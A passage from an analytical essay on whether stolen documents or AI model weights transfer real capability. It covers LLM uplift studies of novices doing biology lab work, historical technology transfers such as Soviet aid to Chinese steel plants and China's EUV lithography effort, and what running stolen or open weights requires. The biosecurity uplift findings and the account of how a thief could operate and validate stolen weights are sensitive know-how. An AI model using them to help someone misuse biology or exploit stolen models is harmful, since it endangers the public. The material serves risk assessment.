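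They also combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model, which estimates that access to LLMs multiplies a beginner's chance of succeeding at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. It also assumes that the five tasks resemble the ones they did not include. The result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval includes both a doubling and no effect.

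Other results also suggested that the models helped modestly. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the group with models completed the step. That group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the group with models came to think them less helpful, while the group without them came to think that lacking them was a bigger disadvantage.

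The group without models is just as informative for the argument about stolen documents. In that group, 55.3 per cent of participants grew human cells, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. The participants who succeeded learned enough from web pages, videos and repeated attempts. A task's reputation for needing apprenticeship is therefore a poor guide to whether a beginner can do it alone. But neither group had a teacher, so we can't tell from the trial how many more would have succeeded with one.

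Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This fits Collins's category of ostensive knowledge, but it also shows that the demonstrator doesn't have to be present. A thief who finds a company's training videos may learn some of what the Glasgow physicists learned by watching Checkhov grease a thread.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

A beginner may fail at the bench because of poor technique, or because they competently carried out the wrong plan. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reanalysed the trial in November 2026 to separate these two causes. For the paper, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

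They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose which pieces to join, and by which method, before joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who had requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed at the physical work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41 per cent) did.

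Bad advice from the models contributed to these failures, and the knowledge people lacked was not tacit. Someone with a laboratory's own instructions would have known which pieces to use and how to join them. About half of the people who got as far as requesting materials therefore failed because they lacked information that a stolen document could have supplied. This is direct evidence that documents can be valuable to a beginner who has the equipment.

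The 41 per cent success rate probably overstates how well the others would have done with the right plan, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even with a plan that could have worked, 17 of the 29 failed, and a lack of practical skill may explain many of these failures.

### Models that beat the experts on paper

The trial's result was surprising partly because language models had done so well on written tests. The best known of these, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In a 2026 essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, writes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists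 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Access to o3 did not noticeably increase how often participants in the trial finished. One reason may be that a model can outscore nearly all the experts on this test and still often be wrong. Human experts answered only 21.1 per cent of the questions without images correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the documentation for a newer AI model. A beginner may spend weeks following some mistakes that an experienced virologist would catch.

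Models do help beginners with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions on a computer, sometimes spending up to 13 hours on one problem. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also did better than experts who had only the internet. The interval for accuracy starts almost exactly where the one for laboratory tasks ends. The two studies measured different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

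The same may be true for professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory.

In Zhang's experiment, the models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. So novices don't get all the help a model could give, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work. A beginner may not know what to ask, or that a photograph would help. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the participants who had models never uploaded an image.

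### Whether text can supply the skill

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemical syntheses needed to make an explosive. From this case and earlier efforts to write down how to produce viruses, they listed what makes such a project succeed, and they argue that language models can put everything on the list into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

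The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can do difficult practical work. We can't infer much from it about how often such people succeed, because we don't know how many others tried and gave up. In the conversations with the models, Brent and McKelvey knew enough to ask good questions and recognise good answers, which a beginner may not. Even if every answer was right, they showed only that a model can describe the work, because nobody carried it out.

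Olvera disagrees in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that delicate laboratory procedures rely on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire through hands-on mentorship rather than reading. The laboratory trial also poses a problem for her argument, since so many beginners learned to grow cells without a mentor.

Both sides are partly right, because text can supply some of the ingredients of practical skill. A language model can pass on a tip that fits in a sentence, such as the need for a short lead in Collins's laser, and unlike a stolen manual it can answer questions. It is harder to give a builder the right tip when he needs it, since he may not know that anything is wrong.

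Recent models still find this difficult. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the real records of laboratories that had reached a decision and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Ryle's bad chess player likewise knew the maxims but could not apply them. The test was a company's own, had only 20 tasks, and graded the agents against what each laboratory had decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

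As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a repeat might find more benefit, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. The forecasters were more cautious. After seeing the 2025 result, they gave a median prediction of 7 per cent for a group using models in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. Better advice should mainly help the people who failed because they had the wrong plan, and it is less clear how much it would help the 17 who had a workable one.

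Machines may do more for people who have no teacher. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, a model called o4-mini-high wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA successfully. A robot that measures and moves liquids does some of the handwork that beginners find hard, just as the PCR machine made exceptional manual skill unnecessary. The user still has to buy the robot, load it and notice when something has gone wrong.

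## Studies of industrial copying and technology transfer

A company that licenses its technology or builds a plant abroad normally wants the new plant to work. It hands over the drawings, answers questions and often sends engineers, which is far more help than a thief can expect. If the transfer is still slow and expensive, secrecy is probably not the main reason. Economists have studied many such transfers. In one, accidents and a diplomatic quarrel left some Chinese steel plants with Soviet machines and teachers, some with only the machines and some with neither.

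### What it costs to share a technology willingly

Copying a drawing is cheap, but getting a factory to work from it may be expensive. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) measured the cost of a transfer as the value of all the resources needed to make it succeed. If an engineer spends a month explaining a free drawing to the people who will use it, the value of that month's work is part of the cost. This measure suits our purposes better than the price of a licence, which depends on how well the two sides bargain.

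The cost of transferring a technology is not a measure of tacit knowledge, because some of the money may go on translating manuals or adapting a design to local materials, which a thief could also pay for. Firms also choose which technologies to transfer. A firm that expected a process to be too hard to move would probably not have tried, so the transfers economists can observe may well be the easier ones.

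The cost also depends on how quickly the firm wants to finish. A related study, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on twenty projects that set up plants abroad with American technology, and estimated that finishing sooner cost more. Haste was especially expensive in large projects and in those using technology that nobody had yet used commercially. If the same is true of copiers, a rich one can make up some of the time it loses through lack of skill by spending more. A copier's delay is then a poor measure of its lack of skill unless we also know what it spent.

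The recipient's existing skills matter at least as much. Hall and Johnson (1970), in *Transfers of United States Aerospace Technology to Japan*, studied four cases in which American aerospace companies passed technology to Japanese ones. They begin with the point that technology can move only in things, such as drawings, tools and specifications, or in people. They argue that a firm that already makes voltage regulators will have little trouble with a new one, and that teaching it will cost the other firm little. If the product is a big technical advance for the recipient, they argue, the transfer will be difficult and expensive.

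They divide a manufacturer's knowledge into three kinds. General technology, which they call the "ticket of admission to the industry", is what every firm in an industry knows, from arithmetic and reading blueprints to designing tools. System-specific technology is what a firm learns by making one product, such as the F-5 fighter, and any other firm that made the F-5 would probably learn it too. Firm-specific technology comes from a company's work as a whole. A company might be unusually good at casting thin walls in metal, and a rival would not learn this just by making the same aircraft.

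Hall and Johnson expect system-specific technology to be the cheapest to transfer, because so much of it is in designs, drawings and tooling. They expect general technology to be the most expensive, even though it is the least secret. Firms can put it into manuals, but recipients may still need costly experience to master it.

This ranking implies that a thief who is new to an industry will struggle to use what he steals. The files he is most likely to steal are about a particular product, so they contain mainly the knowledge that was easiest to transfer anyway. They leave out the general knowledge because everyone at the victim's firm already has it. A competitor in the same industry has that knowledge too and can use the files much sooner, but it would probably have worked out many of the same things while making the product. Hall and Johnson suggest that this is why firms are fairly willing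 to sell system-specific technology. The firms think a sale saves the buyer time and money but reveals nothing they could have kept secret for good.

Japan's aircraft industry shows how quickly a recipient can learn with help. When the Allies lifted their postwar ban on Japanese aircraft production in April 1952, the country had almost no ability to build aircraft. Bombing had destroyed many factories, and experienced staff had retired or moved to other work. Japanese firms spent about two years repairing and overhauling aircraft, mostly for their own air force and the American one, then began building American designs under licence, starting with the F-86F fighter, the T-33A trainer and an antisubmarine aircraft. These programmes prepared them for a more sophisticated fighter, the F-104J. By the mid-1960s they were also selling an airliner of their own design.

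Hall and Johnson credit this mainly to the skilful importing of technology. The American companies supplied data, technology and other assistance, so Hall and Johnson don't claim that the Japanese worked from drawings alone. Japan had also had an impressive aviation industry until 1945, and although much of its engineers' knowledge was out of date, some of the people who had built aircraft were still of working age. The firms repaired other people's aircraft before they built any, which let them handle finished machines while they were still learning.

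### Soviet machines with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build 156 large industrial projects. Of these, 139 went ahead, mostly in heavy industry, with a total value of about 45 per cent of China's GDP in 1949. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed 304 steel plants from these projects for more than forty years, using the Chinese steel association's internal reports on every plant. Each plant was meant to duplicate one of fourteen Soviet plants and to receive the latest Soviet machinery, along with Soviet experts who would train its staff for about three years.

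Almost everything arrived late. Soviet factories had to make the machinery to order and often couldn't keep up. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of it. The experts had to learn to use the new machines before they could teach anyone, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The Chinese plants started work with old domestic equipment while they waited. In July 1960, after relations between the two governments had broken down, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machinery. By then 98 of the steel plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received nothing.

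Three Chinese plants were supposed to copy the same blast furnace works in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan, and nobody replaced it. Soviet experts arrived in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. An American specialist named Clark visited all three plants in the early 1960s. He was impressed by Baotou's systematic quality control and good steel. Taiyuan looked new from a distance but was full of equipment from the 1930s. Tangshan had the modern furnace, but its workers had not been trained, and Clark wrote that they were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking". Their products had many flaws, and they scrapped an enormous amount.

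Tangshan is close to what the argument about stolen documents predicts, because it had both the design and the equipment and still made bad steel. But it is one plant, and Clark saw it only a few years after the furnace arrived. To find out whether it was typical, Giorcelli and Li estimated an equation that, in simplified form, looks like this:

log(output) = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + γ × training

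The plant effect accounts for lasting differences between plants, and the year effect for changes common to all of them. β is the effect of Soviet machines compared with no Soviet help. γ is the additional effect of training in a plant that also had the machines. Both can vary by year, from before the transfer until forty years after it.

| Comparison | Early effect on output | After 20 years | After 40 years |
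|---|---|---|---|
| Machines alone, against no Soviet help | 12.0% higher in year 7 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Machines and training, against machines alone | 7.9% higher in year 2 | 19.1% higher | 48.7% higher |

After forty years, a plant with training made about 49 percent more steel than a plant with only machines. The results for productivity, the amount a plant produces from given inputs, are similar.

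For the first two years, the plants with only machines produced no more than the plants without Soviet help, which Giorcelli and Li attribute to the difficulty of running the machines without proper training. After that, the machines did raise their output. Their staff must have taught themselves a good deal, so the early results support the weak version of the argument.

The advantage then faded, largely because the machines became obsolete. The best steelmakers of the 1960s blew oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and they were beginning to cast steel continuously instead of pouring it into separate moulds. The plants with training were much more likely to adopt both methods, even though China was almost cut off from foreign technology at the time. Plants with only Soviet machines were no more likely to adopt them than plants that had had no Soviet help. The training had also encouraged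 plants to set up their own research laboratories, and these plants went on to open schools for technicians and hire more engineers.

The 48.7 per cent includes forty years of later improvements by the trained staff and their successors, so it does not measure the skill that the other plants lacked in 1960. A copier who can get a stolen design working but does not understand it well enough to improve it may look successful for ten years and then fall behind.

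### What the Soviet experts taught

Much of what the experts taught was explicit and could have been written in a manual, so these results do not prove that tacit knowledge was what had been missing. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and supervisors learned statistics and operational planning. An improved sampling routine cut the time needed to find the chemical composition of hot metal from fifty minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while making it instead of scrapping it at the end. The experts also taught engineers to maintain machines before they broke down.

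The two groups of plants also had different documents. Giorcelli and Li count blueprints as part of the physical transfer, so the plants that received machines but no experts should have had some. But the experts also shared technical data and designs with the plants they visited, and in 1960 they took all the relevant materials with them. A plant that no expert visited therefore probably had fewer documents as well as no teaching. The study compares plants that had machines and some documents with plants that had machines, more documents and three years of teaching. We can't tell from it how a plant would have done with machines and a complete set of documents but no teaching.

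Teaching may well have been necessary even where the content was explicit. In 1957, fewer than 35 per cent of the engineers and technicians in Chinese factories had been educated beyond technical middle school, and a textbook on quality control is little use to someone who can't follow the statistics in it. The Soviet experts were supplying what Hall and Johnson call general technology, which Hall and Johnson expected to be the hardest kind to transplant. The training effect in China should therefore be larger than it would have been if the recipients had already been competent steelmakers.

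The main threat to Giorcelli and Li's conclusion is that the three groups of plants may have differed for other reasons. If officials had sent the experts to the most promising plants, those plants would have done better anyway. Giorcelli and Li found no sign of this. The groups had similar output, productivity and staff in the year before the transfer was due, and similar trends over the five years before that. Their planned delivery dates were also much the same. Officials would have found it hard to send the experts elsewhere, since each team had learned to run particular machines and its translators the vocabulary of a particular project.

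The government did not favour the trained plants afterwards with more loans, better inputs or easier targets. Giorcelli and Li also found no difference in how the Great Leap Forward, the famine that followed it or the campaign to move industry inland affected the groups.

These checks are convincing for anything the authorities recorded, but less so for informal favours or for a talented manager who pressed harder than his colleagues for a visit from the experts. The 304 plants also belonged to only twenty industrial clusters, and one fire or delayed train could affect several plants together, so they do not provide 304 independent pieces of evidence. Giorcelli and Li allow for this by calculating their margins of error by cluster.

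Managers of state-owned plants had reasons to exaggerate their output, but the figures come from internal reports that people elsewhere in the industry checked, and customers could see how much steel arrived. Managers would also have found it hard to fake the share of products that customers rejected as defective, which fell by between 5.6 and 19.1 per cent in plants with training compared with plants that had only machines.

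The pattern extends beyond steel. Across all the industries in the programme, firms that had received only machines were doing no better in 1985 than firms that had received nothing. Firms that had also received training produced 41.5 per cent more value than those with machines alone. Between 1998 and 2013 the gap was 52 per cent. These comparisons are weaker than the ones for steel because, for the other industries, Giorcelli and Li had no yearly data from before the transfers.

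### Copying a finished aircraft

The Soviet Union, which supplied the Chinese plants with machines and wanted them to work, had itself recently copied a foreign bomber without help from its makers. In 1944, three American B-29s made forced landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one apart to measure it. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947, about two years after Stalin ordered it, and Soviet factories went on to build hundreds.

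Tupolev's engineers had no American teachers, but they hardly needed general technology. Soviet factories had just produced warplanes in enormous numbers, and the bureau had designed bombers of its own. It lacked knowledge of this particular aircraft, but could recover much of that from the aircraft itself.

Even so, the engineers couldn't copy everything. American manufacturers used aluminium sheet measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to decide, part by part, whether to accept more weight or less strength. A novice would not have known which choice was safe. The engineers also used Soviet engines and guns. The Tu-4 succeeded partly because its makers were skilled enough to depart from the original where they had to.

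### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

Chinese engineers are now trying to copy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which is much harder. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and chipmakers need EUV machines to make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. They cost about $250 million each, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

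Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The report relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, who said the machine was producing EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

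Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse engineering the company's machines. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, which made them easier to recruit because they still had the technical knowledge but fewer professional ties. In China's recruitment drive for semiconductor experts, signing bonuses started at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and on arrival recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these people. They may be right, but nobody has tried it without them. The project also benefited from components taken from older ASML machines, others bought through intermediaries, and restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

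The project is also trying to record its staff's manual skill. About a hundred recent graduates take apart components from lithography machines and put them back together, while a camera over each desk films them. They earn a bonus if they reassemble a part successfully. The films may capture movements that nobody would think to write down, as the YouTube videos did for beginners in the biology trial, and may help the next group of graduates learn faster.

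Reuters' sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because it is hard to get optics like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Zeiss says the mirrors take months to produce. A Chinese institute made the prototype operational by bringing the light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

This is roughly what we should expect if skill moves with people. The engineers China recruited had worked for ASML, and an ASML engineer can know exactly what a mirror has to do without being able to make one, because that skill is at Zeiss. The team can take the mirrors out of an old machine and measure them, but they can't learn from the measurements how to polish another. Any complicated product poses this problem for a thief, whether he steals files or hires staff, because the company he targets may have bought its most difficult parts from another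 company.

Other details fit the argument less well. The engineers failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, so they made theirs many times larger to get more power. They evidently found a workable substitute for something they couldn't copy, at least for testing. They also benefit from knowing that the technology works. ASML finished its first EUV prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to get the first commercially available chips. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the Chinese team has the advantage that "commercial EUV now exists".

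Secrecy may be slowing the project down. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the work, keeps its teams apart, and one source said members of one team don't know what the others are doing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that this kind of secrecy led weapons programmes to solve the same problem more than once.

By the autumn of 2026 there was still no public report of a chip from the prototype. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described it as a prototype with no chips. In October a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* put its output at 15 watts and described it as years from being viable. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that experts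 doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies to relax their export controls. We can't tell from these reports how far the Shenzhen team has got, since its work is secret and Langdao Silex's light source is a different project.

China has done better with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which prints coarser patterns. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass production and planned to make about five machines that year and roughly twenty in 2027. James puts ASML's output of such machines at 130 a year. The newspaper's source said the Shanghai machine needed more testing and was far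 from matching ASML's. Even these machines may use imported optics. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, describes a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, the builders have made up for the missing skill by obtaining the finished part, much as NNSA did for the B61 bomb.

### What the recipient already knows

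None of these cases shows what documents can do alone, because Japan's aircraft firms had American assistance, the Chinese steel plants had machines, and Tupolev had a whole bomber. But together they suggest that knowledge common to a whole industry is harder to transfer than the details of a particular product. The Soviet engineers and the Japanese firms mainly lacked product details, which a drawing, a finished example or a little help could supply. Many of the Chinese steelworkers lacked the industry-wide knowledge, and machines and blueprints gave them a temporary advantage that they couldn't build on.

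Stolen documents should be most valuable to a copier who can follow them and judge when to depart from them, but who could not soon have written them. The most capable thief probably gains the most when it lacks one or two things, as the Soviet bomb designers did. But a firm that already has nearly all the knowledge could often work out the rest, as Kemp's centrifuge teams did, so the stolen file would save it little work.

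A stolen file can also become more useful as the thief gains skill. Japanese firms that could only overhaul American aircraft in 1952 were building them a few years later. If someone had stolen fighter drawings for them in 1952, the drawings might have gone unused until the factories were ready, and then saved a good deal of work. A government that sees no result from a theft after two or three years can't conclude that the documents were useless, especially if the thief has been training people.

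## Running stolen weights

A thief who has an AI model's weights doesn't have to build anything from them, whereas stolen fighter drawings might have sat unused until a Japanese firm had a factory. Running the weights gives the thief the capability itself rather than a description of it, and the stolen copy is identical to the original, unlike Tupolev's version of the B-29.

If the skill is in the weight file, the argument about stolen documents fails at its first premise. The file's size doesn't protect it either. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), weight files can run to terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. A thief would still need the skill to run the model, but running it probably takes much less skill than training it. Many developers publish their weights for anyone to run, so there is a fair amount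 of evidence about how hard this is.

### What the file needs around it

A weights file is a long list of numbers, usually divided into labelled grids. To produce an answer, a computer has to combine these numbers with the user's text in the way the developer intended. OpenAI describes the calculation for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. The models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of 2,880 numbers. This list passes through a series of blocks. Each block of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, contains 128 small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and selects the four with the highest scores.

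Someone who had the grids without this description could work out some of it from their dimensions, such as the number of experts. He could not tell from the dimensions that the router uses four experts, since the grids would be the same size if it used eight. He would have to try different numbers and see which produced sensible text.

| Needed | What it does | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
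| Architecture specification | Gives the order of the calculations | The output is nonsense, or slightly worse than it should be |
| Tokeniser | Divides text into tokens and numbers them | The model receives the wrong words |
| Input format | Marks who is speaking and where the model should reply | The model may continue the user's message instead of answering it |
| Serving software | Loads the weights onto chips and runs them | The model is slow or makes intermittent errors |
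| Scaffold | Gives the model tools, instructions and memory | The model can chat but can't carry out long tasks |
| Chips and power | Do the arithmetic | The model doesn't run, or runs too slowly to be useful |

At the developer's own site, everything in this table except the chips and power is explicit knowledge. A computer there already carries out every step, so some program or settings file must contain it. In Pavese's terms, the smallest steps in the instructions are ones that a chip can already perform. In the American weapons plants, by contrast, workers learned to make up for what the specifications left out. The developer's engineers may still have tacit knowledge of where to look when the model's answers get worse, or what to change when they move it to other machines. A thief who copies the software as well as the weights, and has the same chips, might not need that knowledge for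 some time.

### One model in numbers

The French company Mistral released the weights of its largest model in October 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights, and uses 52 billion of them for any one token. The rest belong to experts that the router has not chosen for that token. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, plus one that is always on.

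The memory it needs depends on all the parameters, because the router may call on any expert:

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

At one byte each, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes. Developers often compress weights to four bits, or half a byte, which reduces the total to about 0.53 terabytes, plus a little for the scaling factors that compressed formats also store.

The arithmetic depends only on the active parameters. Each of them takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition:

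operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters = 2 × 52 billion = 104 billion

This leaves out the extra work of referring back to earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation.

According to News.at, all the examples in Mistral's documentation run Mistral Large 4 on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most developers use. Nvidia's H200, for instance, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could hold the one-byte version with about 78 gigabytes to spare. The model needs the spare memory to store intermediate results for every token of a conversation, which can be up to a million tokens long. A server with eight H200s draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric kettles.

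The speed usually depends on how fast the chips can read memory, rather than how fast they can do arithmetic. To produce one token in one conversation, they have to fetch all 52 billion active numbers from memory. Eight H200s can fetch at most about 38 terabytes a second, so at one byte per number they could produce no more than about 740 tokens a second. Their arithmetic speed would in theory allow about 150,000. Serving software makes up much of the difference by handling many conversations together, so that the chips fetch a number once and use it for several tokens. A model with poor serving software can therefore be expensive to run but still useful. An intelligence service with fifty analysts could accept a cost per token that would put a company selling to the public out of business.

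A hard question can take many tokens to answer. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have improved their models partly by letting them generate intermediate steps before they answer. If one answer took 50,000 tokens (an invented figure), it would require about five quadrillion operations, and Mistral would charge about ten cents for it at its listed price of $2.10 per million output tokens. That price is not the same as the cost of running the model, but it suggests that running one copy is cheap.

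Training a model takes far more chips than running it. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the documentation for the previous model in the series, the company trained that model on 3,000 H200s, and one server can run it. With eight chips in the server, training took 375 times as many chips, not counting any earlier experiments. A thief with one server is still limited to the work that server can handle, though. Running thousands of copies at once requires a data centre, which stealing the weights does not provide.

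### The same weights on different hosts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K2 model in 2025, and other companies began running it on their own servers and selling access. These hosts had the same weights but differed in how well they knew how to run them, so comparing their results shows fairly well how much that knowledge matters.

Moonshot designed K2 to use tools. When the model needs to search the web, for example, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, and the scaffold carries it out. If the format is wrong, the scaffold can't read the request. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and measures two things. One is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The other is whether the model calls a tool on the same occasions as it does on Moonshot's own service, which the test expresses as an F1 score:

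F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. A host can't be expected to score 100 per cent, because the model's output is partly random. Moonshot's own service averaged 84 per cent over repeated runs, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80.

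In November 2025 the results for one version of K2 included these:

| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | The standard for the others | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| Together | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

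Four outside hosts, including Fireworks and DeepInfra, passed both measures little more than two months after that version came out, so the skill can't be very hard to acquire. But the failures were serious. Nebius's copy made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's, and more than a quarter of the calls were unusable on five of the hosts that passed the first measure.

Moonshot sells its own service, so it had a reason to publicise its competitors' mistakes. But it published the test program and half the requests, so a host that disagreed could check the results. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites an independent evaluation by Andon Labs that also found better tool calls on the official service.

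### Finding the faults

vLLM, listed in the table, is a free serving program that many companies use. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's efforts to match Moonshot's results with it. The first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service.

There were three problems, none of them in the weights. The most damaging was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a model's accompanying files explicitly declare, and Kimi's files had not declared the setting that adds this marker. Second, when an earlier message was blank, vLLM converted it into a list, and Kimi's formatting code copied the list, including its brackets, into the model's input. Third, when the names of past tool calls were in an unfamiliar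 style, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM discarded the resulting call.

After Moonshot corrected its files, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325. Its F1 score was 83.57 per cent, almost the same as the average when Moonshot's service was compared with itself, so the model was calling tools on much the same occasions on both systems. Many of the remaining invalid calls were to tools the model had not been offered. Moonshot's service prevents these with a separate program called the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model can choose. Someone with only the weights would have lacked the Enforcer and might have concluded that the model itself was error-prone.

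These faults resemble the ones Collins's laser builders ran into. Each takes only a sentence to explain, but somebody who didn't know about it could lose days. The engineer found the first one without help, by preparing the model's input separately and sending it in directly, which made most of the failures disappear. A competent thief could have done the same. But the engineer learned from Moonshot's staff that their service renames old tool calls before the model sees them. The engineer also knew that 218 was a bad result only because Moonshot had published a better one. The Glasgow physicists had no such standard for the crystal that Checkhov left behind.

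If the stolen model is already on sale, the thief could check his copy by asking the public service the same questions and comparing the answers. If the model is unreleased, he would need the developer's own test results. Without them, he might run a slightly broken copy for months and think he had stolen a mediocre model.

Hosts had similar trouble with gpt-oss. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes tests in which the company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics competition 32 times on each host. The median score was 93.3 per cent on six hosts, 80 per cent on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 per cent on CompactifAI. CompactifAI's score mostly reflects its decision to sell heavily compressed models. Azure scored lower because it was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should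 reason, so every request got medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed the mistake within days, and by 20 August, about two weeks after the model's release, Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3 per cent.

The smaller differences in these scores mean little. The competition has 30 questions, so a host that scored 83.3 per cent got one more right than a host that scored 80.

Such differences have outlasted the early problems. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied a later Kimi model, calls them "widespread" and attributes a significant share of the odd scores to hosts and users choosing the wrong values for two settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The right values were 1.0 and 0.95. Moonshot concluded that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must be open too.

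Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a regular index of hosts in August 2026. It runs the official weights itself and compares each host with that installation, so its standard doesn't depend on the developer's service. The causes of lost accuracy it names include compressed weights, custom-written programs for the chips and bugs. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* adds limits on the length of answers and differences in how hosts handle long conversations.

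Several of these are ways of saving money. A host that compresses a model until it makes more mistakes may know how to run it well. The difference in quality between hosts therefore exaggerates how hard it is to run a model properly. Customers usually can't see the difference, so a host may have had little reason to try harder until somebody published a ranking.

### Owners' mistakes and unfamiliar chips

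Developers also make mistakes with their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) admits that three faults in the company's systems had made the answers of its Claude models intermittently worse between August and early September of that year. InfoQ (2025) gives the details:

- Anthropic's system sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4.
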